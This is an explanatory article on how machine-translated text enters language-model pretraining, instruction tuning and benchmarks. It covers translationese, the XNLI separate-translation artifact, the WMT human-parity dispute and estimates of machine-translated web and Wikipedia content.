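# Machine-translated data in the training and evaluation of language models

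## What machine-translated data is and why developers use it

Machine-translated data is text that software has translated from one language into another and that developers use to train or test a language model. Machine translation (MT) includes translation by dedicated systems and by general language models instructed to translate. The original text is usually in English. Native data, by contrast, is text, instructions or test questions that a person originally wrote in the language in which developers use them.

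Training a language model takes at least two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large corpus, often trillions of tokens long. The model gains most of its ability in a language at this stage, but afterwards it only continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning then trains it on pairs of requests and good responses. To measure how well the resulting model works, developers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring method. One widely used benchmark is MMLU, an English multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

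Translated text can enter at each of these points. Developers translate English documents for pretraining, and their web crawls also pick up pages that website owners had already machine-translated. For instruction tuning, they translate English request-and-response pairs. They also translate benchmark questions with their answer options, and prompts that a model must answer in its own words. For example, in *Aya Dataset*, Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 200 English prompts into 101 languages to test how models write in them.

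### The shortage of native text

Developers use machine-translated data mainly because most languages have very little text online. They commonly start from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but together they account for only 0.057% of the pages in that archive, according to *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) by Data Science for Social Impact, a lab at the University of Pretoria. Part of the gap exists because automatic language detectors label some Hausa pages as Arabic and some Chichewa posts as English. Better detection recovers some text, but not enough. When the lab combined its own crawl with the best open collections, it got 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages, and about half of those tokens were in Afrikaans or Swahili.

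Languages with many speakers and plenty of websites also have far less web text than English. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that 40.6% of pages in the July 2026 crawl were in English, 1.3% in Turkish, and 0.7% each in Persian and Arabic. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Indian research lab AI4Bharat, compares two open web collections. FineWeb has over 14 trillion English words, more than a thousand times the 11.17 billion Hindi words in its multilingual counterpart.

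Most languages are low-resource, meaning that little digital text is available for training. *ABAQUS* (2026), an index of resources for 8,168 languages, finds at least one published grammar for only 36% of them. The shortage of text also limits MT, because MT systems need text to learn from. NLLB, the system that Singh and colleagues used, handles about 200 languages and dialects, with very uneven quality. So MT mostly helps languages that have enough text for a usable translation system but too little for a good language model.

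The alternative is to ask people to write the data. Aya, a project of the Cohere For AI community, did this for instruction tuning and was the largest such effort when it appeared in 2024. Over a year, 2,997 registered volunteers in 119 countries produced 204,114 request-and-response pairs in 65 languages. About 139,000 were new, and the rest were edits of existing pairs. The median language had 15 contributors, but Zulu and Sindhi each had only one, and Kurdish had just 79 pairs. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers started strongly but had to withdraw when civil war broke out.

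The same team also built a second collection automatically. They translated 19 existing datasets with NLLB and fitted others into request templates written by fluent speakers. This produced 513 million pairs in 114 languages, roughly 2,500 times as many pairs as in the first collection. Volunteers who rated samples preferred the natively written pairs (about 81% approval), though every translated dataset with enough votes also got more approval than disapproval. These results help explain why developers translate data, but approval votes are less useful for judging what they lose by it.

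Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) point out in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* that most multilingual test sets were made by translation partly because it also gives developers the same questions in every language. If a model scores 80% in English and 60% in Thai on the same questions, the difference can be read as how much worse the model is in Thai, but only if the translated questions are as good as the originals.

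### How a translation pipeline works

The Indian-language corpus from NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, for example, contains about 2.8 trillion tokens in 22 languages, all translated from English.

Developers first choose which English documents to translate. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat sample in chosen proportions from Nemotron-CC v2, a collection of curated web text and model-written material. About two-fifths of their sample is question-and-answer text that a model generated from web pages, and the rest includes web prose, mathematics and code. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method for a corpus in 36 languages, drawing 155 million documents at random from the web pages that a quality classifier had scored highest.

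Next, the developers pick a translator, and the languages with the least native text tend to get a weaker one. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat found that specialist systems scored well on single sentences, but that these scores did not consistently predict how a system would handle a whole document with tables, equations and code. They chose Gemma-4-31B, a general language model from Google, for the twelve larger languages and a specialist system for the other ten. Idahl and colleagues had one native speaker in each of seven languages rate ten documents from six systems, without knowing which system had produced each translation. Tower+, a language model specialised for translation, came first in every language. It covers only some of the 36 languages in the corpus, so the translations for 20 of the 36 come only from much smaller models that translate one sentence at a time.

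NVIDIA and AI4Bharat translate only documents of fewer than 4,096 tokens and give the model each one whole, so that it has the context of every paragraph. They prompt it to leave code, formulas and web addresses unchanged. Sentence-level systems need extra software to split a document and reassemble it. Translation can take a lot of computation. The Tower+ part of the MultiSynt/MT corpus, for example, took about 3.1 million GPU-hours.

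In the last stage, filtering, Gemma-4-31B acts as an LLM judge, a language model that scores a model's output. It compares each translation with the English, marks the errors and gives a score from 0 to 100. The developers keep translations that score at least 75. They send the rest back for a rewrite, with the judge's comments, and discard any that fall below 75 again. In the finished corpus, 93% of the Hindi text had passed at the first attempt, compared with only 57% of the Kannada. Each remaining document keeps an identifier that links it to its English source.

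One model both translates and judges, which is a reason to question how far this filter can be trusted. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat planted errors in translations, the judge was worst at detecting omissions and leftover English words. They have not yet established how well its scores agree with native speakers for the ten smaller languages. They also built translated benchmarks with a stricter pass mark of 98, but native speakers still rejected 26.9% of the sampled items that had passed the automatic check. A filter like this probably removes the worst translations, but a pass is weak evidence that a particular text is sound.

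### Errors, translationese and source culture

Even good filtering removes only some of the imperfections in a translated dataset. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*: errors, unnatural style, and culture and knowledge carried over from the source language.

> Invented example: The server brings the check, which comes to $40. Mia leaves the customary tip. About how much does she pay altogether? (A) $40 (B) $42 (C) $48 (D) $60

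The answer key gives C. Suppose a system translates the question into German and renders "check" as *Scheck*, which means a bank cheque. The German word for a restaurant bill is *Rechnung*. *Scheck* is a translation error, a place where the translation changes, loses or garbles the meaning of the source. In the translation, the waiter hands over a cheque for $40, and it is unclear why Mia should pay anything.

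Even with that word corrected, the next sentence still reads *Mia hinterlässt das übliche Trinkgeld*, which follows "leaves the customary tip" word for word. It is grammatical and any German speaker would understand it, but in German it is more natural to "give" a tip (*gibt*) than to leave one. This is an example of translationese, the systematic ways in which translated text, even when correct, differs from text originally written in the language.

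A careful editor can also fix the verb, which makes the German correct. The answer key is still C, because American diners customarily tip about 20%. Germans more often tip 5 to 10%, so a German reader could sensibly choose B, and the translated question tests whether the reader knows American restaurant customs. The question contains source-culture content, meaning knowledge and assumptions from the source language's culture, which remain even in a perfect translation.

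Errors and translationese are both translation artifacts because translating introduces them, and a better translator can reduce them. The American tip was already in the original question, so even a better translation would still contain it. Someone would have to rewrite the question for German readers or replace it.

The same problems occur in real data. One of the English prompts in the Aya project was "Which is a species of fish? Bleak or Weary". The bleak is a small freshwater fish, but NLLB translated the two options into Spanish as words meaning "discouraged" and "tired". Professional editors corrected the first to *alburno*, the Spanish name for the fish, but Singh and colleagues remark that some such prompts may not carry over well even when translated correctly. In this case the trick is lost because *alburno*, unlike "bleak", doesn't look like an adjective. The team also removed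 prompts that relied on American culture, such as one asking why NFL football is called football when the players mainly use their hands.

### The features of translationese

Translation errors need little theory, but translationese has a literature of its own, and it is older than machine translation of any quality. Martin Gellerstam introduced the term in 1986. In 1993 Mona Baker proposed that some features turn up in translations whatever the languages involved, namely simplification, explicitation and normalisation. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, sets beside these a fourth, interference, which the translation scholar Gideon Toury described as a basic law of translation. With an invented example for each:

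- Simplification means fewer different words and plainer constructions: "vast", "immense" and "sprawling" all come out as the ordinary word for "big".
- Explicitation means spelling out what the source left implicit: "It rained; we stayed in" becomes "It rained, and therefore we stayed in."
- Normalisation means exaggerating what is typical of the target language and smoothing away oddities: a speaker's broken half-sentence turns into a complete, tidy one.
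- Interference means carrying over patterns of the source language: *hinterlässt* in the German question copies the English "leaves".

The differences are small in any one sentence but consistent over many. In *Translationese and Its Dialects*, Koppel and Ordan (2011) compared European Parliament speeches originally in English with speeches that human translators had put into English from five other languages. "Therefore" made up 0.29% of the words in the translations and 0.15% in the originals. They then trained a simple classifier on only the frequencies of 300 function words, such as "the", "of" and "also", so that it could not rely on the topic of a speech. It distinguished translated from original passages, each just under 2,000 words long, with 96.7% accuracy. A second classifier identified the source language of translated passages with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

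Translationese is much harder to detect in short texts. In *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026), classifiers that used simple structural features reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 74 to 84% on documents but only about 60% on single segments, where chance is 50%. Benchmark questions are often that short, so a detector may find no translationese in a given question even when it is common across the benchmark.

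People are worse than software at recognising translated text. According to *Lost in Translationese?* (2023), earlier studies found that human raters cannot do it accurately. A sample may therefore contain translationese even if an annotator finds it natural. Human correction of machine translations does not remove translationese either. Toral found that machine translations edited by people were simpler, more normalised and closer to the source language than translations people made from scratch.

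All four features were first described in human translations, but they also appear in MT. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, reviews studies in which machine output has less varied structure than human translation and a poorer vocabulary than native text. Large language models translate less literally than older systems did, but even their best output can still be distinguished from native text.

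### MQM, COMET and round-trip translation

Studies of translated data use a few standard tools to tell these problems apart. The most detailed is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators mark each error in a translation and record its type, such as mistranslation or omission, and its severity. The score is a weighted count of these errors. MQM is slow and requires annotators who know both languages well, so NVIDIA and AI4Bharat had a language model apply an MQM-style checklist instead.

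COMET is a family of neural models trained on human judgements to estimate translation quality. Some versions compare the translation with a human reference translation, while others need only the source and can run over billions of sentences. *NiuTrans.LMT* (2025) used one of the source-only versions, CometKiwi, to score and select sentence pairs for training a translation system. A later version, xCOMET, also marks where the errors are in a sentence. MQM and COMET both measure whether a translation is faithful and reads well, so neither would penalize the American tip if it were translated into good German.

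Round-trip translation means translating a text into another language and back. It is useful for experiments because the content stays native while the wording picks up translation artifacts. Chen and colleagues took instruction data written by Chinese speakers and translated it into English and back. If a model trained on the result does worse than one trained on the original, the damage must come from translation and not from foreign content. However, the text has been machine-translated twice, so the method may overstate the harm of a single pass.

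Some developers also use the round trip as a quality check, comparing the returned text with the original. *ML2B* (2025) does this for a benchmark that GPT-4o translated, alongside checks by bilingual annotators. On its own, the comparison can miss serious errors. The German *Scheck* translates back into English as "check", so the returned question would match the original exactly.

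## Sentence pairs translated separately in the XNLI benchmark

In 2020, Artetxe and colleagues showed that the way translators produced XNLI, a popular benchmark, had misled researchers about how well multilingual models work. Machine-translation researchers had found a related problem two years earlier in the test sets for their own systems.

### Translated input and the claim of human parity

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs a competition in translating news. To save money, its organisers used each test set in both directions. The Chinese–English set of 2017 had 2,001 sentence pairs. Human translators produced half of them by translating Chinese news into English and the other half by translating English news into Chinese. So when a system was tested on translating Chinese into English, half of its input had itself been translated from English.

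In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (March 2018), a Microsoft team used this set to claim that its system had matched human translators. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for the system's translations and their scores for human ones.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, asked five bilingual evaluators to rank a sample of the same translations, and split the results by original language. The human translations were significantly better for sentences first written in Chinese. For sentences first written in English, Microsoft's system ranked slightly but not significantly higher. The Chinese translated from English was also simpler. The ratio of different words to total words was 13% higher in the original Chinese. Unlike in Microsoft's evaluation, two of the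 evaluators were professional translators and all five saw the neighbouring sentences. But when Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings, the human advantage again appeared only for original Chinese. Another reply, *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), found that raters preferred the human translations more strongly when they judged whole documents instead of single sentences.

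The problem also affected languages other than Chinese. Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, rescored the WMT competitions of 2016 to 2018, which covered 17 translation directions. In all 17, translated input raised the score of the best system, although for Russian to English the effect was close to zero in one year. The largest difference was for English to Turkish in 2017, where the best system scored about 40 out of 100 on original English and about 65 on translated English. Counting only original input also changed some rankings, and one Russian–English system moved from fifth place to joint first. The effect tended to be larger where translation was weaker, so these test sets probably raised expectations most for the languages with the poorest MT.

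### The benchmark and three ways of using it

In the WMT competitions, translated text made the test easier. In XNLI it made the test harder.

XNLI tests natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The correct answer is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise.

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) built *XNLI* from 7,500 English sentence pairs. For each premise, they asked crowdworkers to write three hypotheses, one for each possible answer. Professional translators then translated the pairs into 14 other languages, including Swahili and Urdu. They translated premises and hypotheses separately because the team did not want them to add context missing from the English hypotheses. The team copied the correct answers from the English pairs.

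XNLI's creators knew that translation might change a pair's correct answer, and found a Chinese pair where it had. In English, "standing" implies "upright", but the Chinese hypothesis said "sitting upright". Such cases seem to be rare, since bilingual annotators reproduced the agreed English answer for 85% of a sample of English pairs and 83% of a sample of French ones. Artetxe and colleagues later found a different problem, which affects pairs whose answers are still correct.

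XNLI itself is only for testing. For training, researchers use MultiNLI, a much larger English collection that crowdworkers wrote in the same way. They fine-tune a model on it, which means training an already pretrained model further on examples of one task. There are three common ways to get from English training data to a test in, say, Thai:

- **Zero-shot transfer:** fine-tune a multilingual model on the English data and test it on the Thai pairs.
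- **Translate-train:** machine-translate the training data into Thai, fine-tune the multilingual model on that, and test it on the Thai pairs.
- **Translate-test:** fine-tune an English model on the English data, and machine-translate the Thai test pairs into English.

In both zero-shot transfer and translate-test, the model is trained on original text but tested on translated text. In translate-test, the pairs have been translated twice, from English into Thai by a person and back into English by a machine. Conneau and colleagues noted that this mismatch might explain part of the drop in accuracy outside English, but researchers commonly attribute the whole drop to the change of language.

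### How separate translation removes shared words

The problem begins with MultiNLI, the English training data. A crowdworker who has to write something that the premise implies can reuse some of its words, and *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that MultiNLI's workers did this too often. As a result, when every word of a hypothesis also appears in the premise, "entailment" is almost always the right answer in MultiNLI. A model can learn this rule without learning much about what the sentences mean. The rule is wrong in general, since "the lawyer saw the actor" does not imply "the actor saw the lawyer". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a test made of pairs like this one, and found that models trained on MultiNLI tend to follow the rule.

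Now suppose that one translator puts a premise into Spanish, another translator puts its hypothesis into Spanish, and a machine then translates both back into English for translate-test. This example is invented:

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Hypothesis words also in premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original English | The old woman bought a small car because the bus no longer stops in her village. | The old woman bought a car. | 6 of 6 |
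| Spanish | La anciana se compró un coche pequeño porque el autobús ya no para en su pueblo. | La mujer mayor adquirió un automóvil. | 2 of 6 |
| English again | The old lady bought herself a small car because the bus no longer stops in her village. | The elderly woman purchased an automobile. | 1 of 6 |

All of these translations are acceptable, and the premise still implies the hypothesis. But the second translator could not see that the premise used *anciana* and *coche*, and chose different, equally good words. The Spanish sentences share only *la* and *un*, and the final English pair shares only "the", so a model that relies on shared words is likely to answer "neutral". A translator who saw both sentences would probably have used the same words in each.

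The models' answers fit this account. In XNLI, each of the three answers is correct for a third of the pairs. Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model, on the original English data. It answered "entailment" for 32.4% of the English pairs, but for only 27.0% on average in the other 14 languages, while "neutral" rose from 33.2% to 37.8%. Adjusting the model's bias toward each answer until all three came up equally often was enough alone to raise its average accuracy from 81.0% to 82.4%. For RoBERTa, an English model used for translate-test, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 80.6%. The adjustment relied on knowing how often each answer was correct in the test, so it is useful for diagnosis but would not be a fair way to score a model.

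### Training on round-trip translations

If the mismatch between training and test text causes these errors, training on translated text should reduce them. Artetxe and colleagues therefore machine-translated MultiNLI into Spanish or Finnish and back into English, translating premises and hypotheses separately. In another version, they left the data in Spanish or Finnish.

More varied training data can also improve a model. To rule out that explanation, they replaced the original sentences with translations instead of adding to them, and gave each repeated sentence the same translation every time, so the number of different examples stayed the same. The table shows accuracy on XNLI's development set, averaged over 15 languages and five training runs.

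| Training text | RoBERTa, translate-test | XLM-R, zero-shot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original English | 77.7% | 81.0% |
| English, round trip through Spanish | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| English, round trip through Finnish | 82.3% | 83.2% |
| Spanish machine translation | not applicable | 82.9% |
| Finnish machine translation | not applicable | 83.4% |

On XNLI's separate test set, their best versions beat the best earlier results by 4.3 points for translate-test and 2.8 points for zero-shot transfer. About half a point of each gain came from adjusting how often the models chose each answer, this time done fairly, using the development set.

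XLM-R reached 77.9% accuracy on sentence pairs machine-translated into English when it was trained on original English, but 80.5% when it was trained on machine-translated Finnish. Switching from original text in training to translated text in testing lowered accuracy more than switching from Finnish to English.

Round-trip translation might still have improved the training data in some general way. To check this, Artetxe and colleagues needed a non-English test set that had not been translated. None existed, so Spanish speakers wrote 2,490 new pairs. On these, XLM-R scored 81.0% after training on original English and between 80.8% and 81.4% after training on the various translated versions, so translating the training data made no clear difference. They then had professionals translate the Spanish pairs into English. On the English versions, round-trip training through Finnish raised RoBERTa's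 accuracy from 78.7% to 80.5%. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because round-trip training improved accuracy on English pairs when those pairs were translations.

Round-trip training also made the models worse at some things. Artetxe and colleagues ran RoBERTa on English stress tests, each targeting one weakness. Accuracy fell from 72.9% to 56.6% on pairs that depend on recognising opposites, and from 65.7% to 57.2% on pairs that require reasoning about numbers, probably because translation blurs the exact wording these pairs depend on. But it rose from 64.9% to 80.6% on pairs with misleading word overlap.

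The models therefore scored higher on XNLI mostly because they had stopped relying on a cue that translation weakens, and the higher scores do not show that they had become better at applying what they learned in English to other languages. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that XLM-R was already better at cross-lingual transfer than its XNLI scores suggested. They also reinterpret translate-train, which researchers designed to let a model train in the language of the test. On XNLI's Spanish pairs, XLM-R scored 87.5% after training on machine-translated Spanish, 87.1% after machine-translated Finnish, and 85.5% after original English. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on translated text, whatever its language.

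It is also debatable whether translation is at fault. Artetxe and colleagues point out that one could argue the high overlap in the English data is the artifact, and that translation partly removes it. On that view, the translated pairs are the better test of understanding. They are still not comparable with the English pairs, however, and most people used XNLI to compare languages.

The harm translation does depends on how the translators worked. Artetxe and colleagues repeated the experiment on question answering, where a model has to find the answer in a passage. On MLQA, a benchmark in seven languages, round-trip training raised RoBERTa's translate-test score only from 61.8 to 62.4 out of 100, and zero-shot results hardly changed. Results on a second benchmark, XQuAD, were inconclusive. The translators of both benchmarks had seen the relevant passage text while translating each question,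 so they could keep the wording consistent. For future benchmarks, the team recommends writing the items in each language, starting from a language other than English, or at least translating whole documents together.

### Later tests and attempts at repair

Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, tested the explanation by changing the translator. They trained the NLLB translation system to translate a premise and its hypothesis together, which raised RoBERTa's translate-test accuracy on XNLI from 79.9% to 83.8%. Training NLLB on the same data one sentence at a time raised accuracy to only 80.8%, so most of the gain came from translating the two sentences jointly.

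Round-trip training data gave 85.2% with the ordinary translator and 85.9% with the improved one. Combining the two remedies adds little over using either alone, as one would expect if they fix the same problem. This time the team added the round-trip data to the original data, which made the training set many times larger, so some of that gain may come from the extra variety. Of the six tasks they studied, XNLI was hurt most by the mismatch between original and translated text.

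Shared words cannot be the whole explanation, because a similar effect appears in a task with no second sentence. *Translation Deserves Better* (2024) studied visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image. Humans had translated the test questions from English into seven languages, and machines had translated them back into English. Twelve models trained on original English questions averaged 51.8% on these translated questions. After training on round-trip translations, all twelve improved, and the average rose to 53.1%. On original English questions, the average fell from 56.9% to 55.1%. Training on both kinds of text gave 53.9% on the translated questions and 56.5% on the originals, so most of this drop is avoidable.

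Two native speakers also examined 200 questions translated from Korean, all of which a model got wrong after training on original text but right after round-trip training. More than 60% contained no crucial translation error. Most of these were paraphrases of the English question, so a change of wording was enough to change the model's answer.

Another approach is to leave the training text unchanged and remove translationese from the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words and sentences inside it. In *Towards Debiasing Translation Artifacts*, Dutta Chowdhury, Jalota and colleagues (2022) trained a linear classifier to tell translated from original sentences by their embeddings. They removed the direction w that the classifier relied on by replacing each embedding h with h − (h·w / w·w)w. They trained a new classifier on what was left and repeated the process until no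 classifier did better than chance. Before the first removal, the best classifiers were right 79 to 86% of the time, depending on the languages.

The benefit for inference was small. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model on sentence embeddings of English pairs that had been translated into German and back. On original test pairs it scored 63.5%, and removing the translationese directions raised this to 64.9%, compared with 65.6% for a model trained on original text. On round-trip test pairs, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 60.1%. They take this to mean that a linear classifier cannot detect all of translationese. Another, simpler reason is probably that the method edits each sentence's representation separately, so it cannot restore the word overlap that a pair lost in translation.

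### Models that answer from a prompt

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models fine-tuned on the task, which learned to rely on overlap from the fine-tuning data. Today, people more often give a general language model an instruction, perhaps with a few examples, without training it on the task. Such a model has had less opportunity to learn the habits of MultiNLI's crowdworkers.

It may still have picked up something similar. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, put eight MultiNLI examples in a prompt and tested ten models on HANS. A model that relied entirely on such shortcuts would get every "entailment" pair right and every other pair wrong. GPT-4 got 97% of the "entailment" pairs right and 64% of the others, which fell to 58% when it was asked to reason in words first. Mueller and colleagues conclude that large prompted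 models also use these shortcuts, but less than smaller fine-tuned ones do. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) also links size and longer training to better handling of word overlap in models fine-tuned on such tasks.

HANS is in English, so these results are not direct evidence about translated pairs. *Translation Deserves Better* includes a small test of machine-translated text, in which GPT-4-Vision, a prompted model, answered 300 yes-or-no questions. It scored 60.7% on the original English questions and an average of 58.3% on the machine-translated English ones. That difference is small for so few questions, and mistranslations could explain it.

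GPT-4 and the other models in these experiments are also far weaker than those of 2026. A current model that answers from a prompt probably loses less on XNLI than XLM-R did, but that is a guess from old evidence. The original result still applies to the smaller models that developers fine-tune on MultiNLI and compare across languages. XNLI remains a standard test for such comparisons, and *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), which adds Burmese, calls it "a canonical benchmark".

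## Machine-translated text already on the web

Developers who train on a web crawl, unlike users of XNLI, can rarely look up whether or how a text was translated, because most websites don't label machine-translated pages. Free MT has been online since late 1997, so these pages have accumulated for decades, and many come from systems much worse than today's. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal et al., 2024) presents a way to estimate how common they are without labels.

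### Counting the languages of each sentence

The team, mostly at Amazon, started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs that earlier researchers had extracted from 32 Common Crawl snapshots taken between December 2017 and February 2020. Those researchers used LASER, a neural model that gives similar embeddings to sentences with the same meaning in different languages, and paired sentences whose embeddings were close. The sentences in each pair are therefore probably translations, but the collection doesn't indicate which sentence came first.

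Thompson and colleagues then merged pairs that had a sentence in common. For example, if one pair links "hello" to Spanish "hola" and another links "hello" to Portuguese "olá", all three go into one group. They processed the most similar pairs first and used each sentence only once. After removing near-duplicates, they had 2.2 billion groups containing 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. They call the number of languages in a group its multi-way parallelism, which is 3 for the "hello" group.

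Finally, they estimated translation quality with CometQE, a COMET model that needs no reference translation. They scored samples of a million sentence pairs in eight directions between large languages, such as English to German. The quality column gives the average score across the eight directions.

| Languages in the group | Share of groups | Share of sentences | Quality score | Length of English sentences (characters) |
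| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 62.5% | 42.9% | 74.5 | 103.7 |
| 3–4 | 26.2% | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86.0 |
| 5–7 | 8.1% | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 11.7% | 68.3 | 59.9 |

Quality fell in all eight directions, and it also fell when the team compared sentences of similar length. The most likely explanation is MT. A publisher who pays people to translate a text into eight languages presumably cares about the result, so human translations in large groups should be at least as good as those in small ones. With software, each extra language costs almost nothing, and a site owner can add thirty without checking any.

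This is an inference from averages, but some other evidence supports it. The creators of ParaCrawl, another collection of translated web text, told the team that for low-resource languages that popular MT systems support, simple rules for recognising common translation plug-ins had removed most of the sentence pairs they scraped.

Low-resource languages have the most multi-way text. Average parallelism was 4.0 for the ten languages with the most data in ccMatrix and 8.6 for the ten with the least. In the smallest languages, a sentence that has a translation therefore tends to belong to the kind of group with the worst quality.

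Besides being shorter, the sentences in these groups are more predictable, with lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text). When professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, "conversation and opinion" made up 22.5% of sentences in two-language groups and 40.1% in groups of eight or more languages.

The team looked up 100 of these highly parallel opinion sentences online. Most came from articles that had taken little effort or expertise to write, such as six tips for new boat owners. The English showed no sign of being a translation. Thompson and colleagues conclude that websites produced the articles in English, probably to earn advertising money, and then machine-translated them into many languages. If so, the text was poor even before translation. They checked only one topic, so the same may not be true of the others.

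### What the 57% figure measures

In this work, 57.1% of the 6.4 billion sentences in the collection belong to groups of three or more languages. This figure is commonly misread as the share of all web text that is machine-translated. The team built the collection from translated pairs, so every sentence in it already had at least one apparent translation. The collection excludes sentences with no match in another language, which are the great majority for large languages. Only 9.4% of the unique English sentences in the underlying crawls had a match, and 17.5% of the French ones.

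The 57.1% figure also includes original sentences. If each group of three or more languages contains one original, about 820 million of the 3.6 billion sentences in those groups are not translations. Translations in these groups would then make up about 44% of the collection, including some made by people.

Thompson and colleagues claim that MT produced a large fraction of all web text in low-resource languages. This is plausible, but they had the total number of sentences for only the 54 largest of the 90 languages, so they could not calculate the translated share for the other 36, where it is probably highest.

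### Missed translations and false matches

The method may understate the amount of translated text. It only finds a translation if the crawl also contains a matching sentence in another language, so it misses pages whose source was never crawled. LASER also fails to match sentences more often in low-resource languages. A page machine-translated into just one language ends up in a two-language group, and its parallelism count is then too low to distinguish it from human translation.

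It could also overstate the amount of MT. People have translated the Bible and many official documents into dozens of languages. Religious sentences make up 3.4% of groups in two languages and 5.4% of groups in eight or more, and some of that increase may be scripture. Stock phrases that people wrote independently in several languages can also match. Common Crawl finds new pages by following links, and many sites link to their own translations, so the archive may overrepresent translated pages.

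The quality scores could be misleading too. In a large group, two sentences may be linked only through a third, so small mismatches can add up and lower the score even if every translation is good. But LASER's similarity scores were higher for multi-way text, so loose matching is less likely to be the main cause of the low quality scores. LASER also scores machine translations as closer to the source than human ones, so its higher scores fit the MT explanation. These problems don't seem to overturn the conclusion that MT dominates the largest groups, though the exact proportions are uncertain.

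### Newer measurements in Yiddish and Slovak

These crawls ended in February 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. More recent work covers single languages in more detail. In *MameloshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) audited all 143,708 pages labelled Yiddish in mC4, a widely used multilingual web corpus. Only 42.2% came from sites they had verified as native Yiddish. At least 29.8% appeared to be machine-translated, and 21.9% were actually Hebrew, which uses the same script.

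Katz and colleagues looked for machine-translated pages by applying the idea of parallelism to whole websites. They searched for web addresses with a Yiddish language code, such as a "yi." prefix, and counted how many other languages each site appeared in. In samples of 50 sites, the suspected machine-translated sites had an average of 25 language editions and the native sites fewer than one. Government portals can also have many editions, some with real Yiddish pages. But most of the suspected sites offered gambling, games or pornography, which are unlikely subjects for public Yiddish websites because most Yiddish speakers today live in strictly Orthodox Jewish communities.

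Vocabulary provided a separate check. Words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin made up 10.2% of content words on native pages but only 3.6% on the suspected pages, as one would expect from translation systems that replace such words with Germanic or international ones.

Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, had a language model search for systematic defects in the 26.5 million Slovak documents of FineWeb2, the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb. Among other defects, the model found a suspected machine-translated content farm of 73,835 documents, or 0.28% of the Slovak portion, on sites with addresses beginning "slo.". The documents had passed FineWeb2's filters, and extra language detectors disagreed with the Slovak label on only 12 of them.

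A Slovak speaker then judged 14 of the documents without knowing their source and found one defective, compared with 2 of 25 in a random sample of the corpus. But Šuppa and colleagues had asked whether each text was Slovak and usable, not whether it was a translation. The model may have been wrong about the farm, or the translations may be good enough to pass as ordinary Slovak.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measures AI-generated text rather than MT. It estimates that a language model had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in the August 2026 crawl. The share was higher for pages only in English (32.8%) than for pages with no English (17.0%), whereas MT is concentrated in smaller languages. The two categories overlap to an unknown extent, since AI detectors can also flag translations. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*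 (2024) describes 57 Italian articles that one detector flagged as AI-generated, although their creator had noted that they were translations from French Wikipedia.

### Machine-translated Wikipedias

Developers usually treat Wikipedia as high-quality text, and for small languages it can be a large part of the text available. *FineWeb2* (2025) covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half of the documents come from sites related to Wikipedia or the Bible.

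Some of these Wikipedias contain a lot of unedited MT. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, a 2025 MIT Technology Review article, reports that volunteers working on four African languages put the share of uncorrected machine translations in their editions at 40 to 60% of articles. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated portions. These are rough estimates, but they come from people who know the editions well or from direct inspection.

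Wikimedia has accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them had contributed in two decades, a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee wrote in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Machine translation and AI tools had frequently produced nonsense. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders, according to Eurac Research's *Greenland*. Such pages would also look like Greenlandic to a developer who doesn't know the language.

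*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) used Wikipedia's edit history to flag articles that editors had created with Wikipedia's own translation tool or that bots had written or heavily edited. It flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), 15% of Hindi articles, and at most 7% of articles in most European languages. The count includes translations that editors corrected carefully, but it misses text pasted in from other translation systems.

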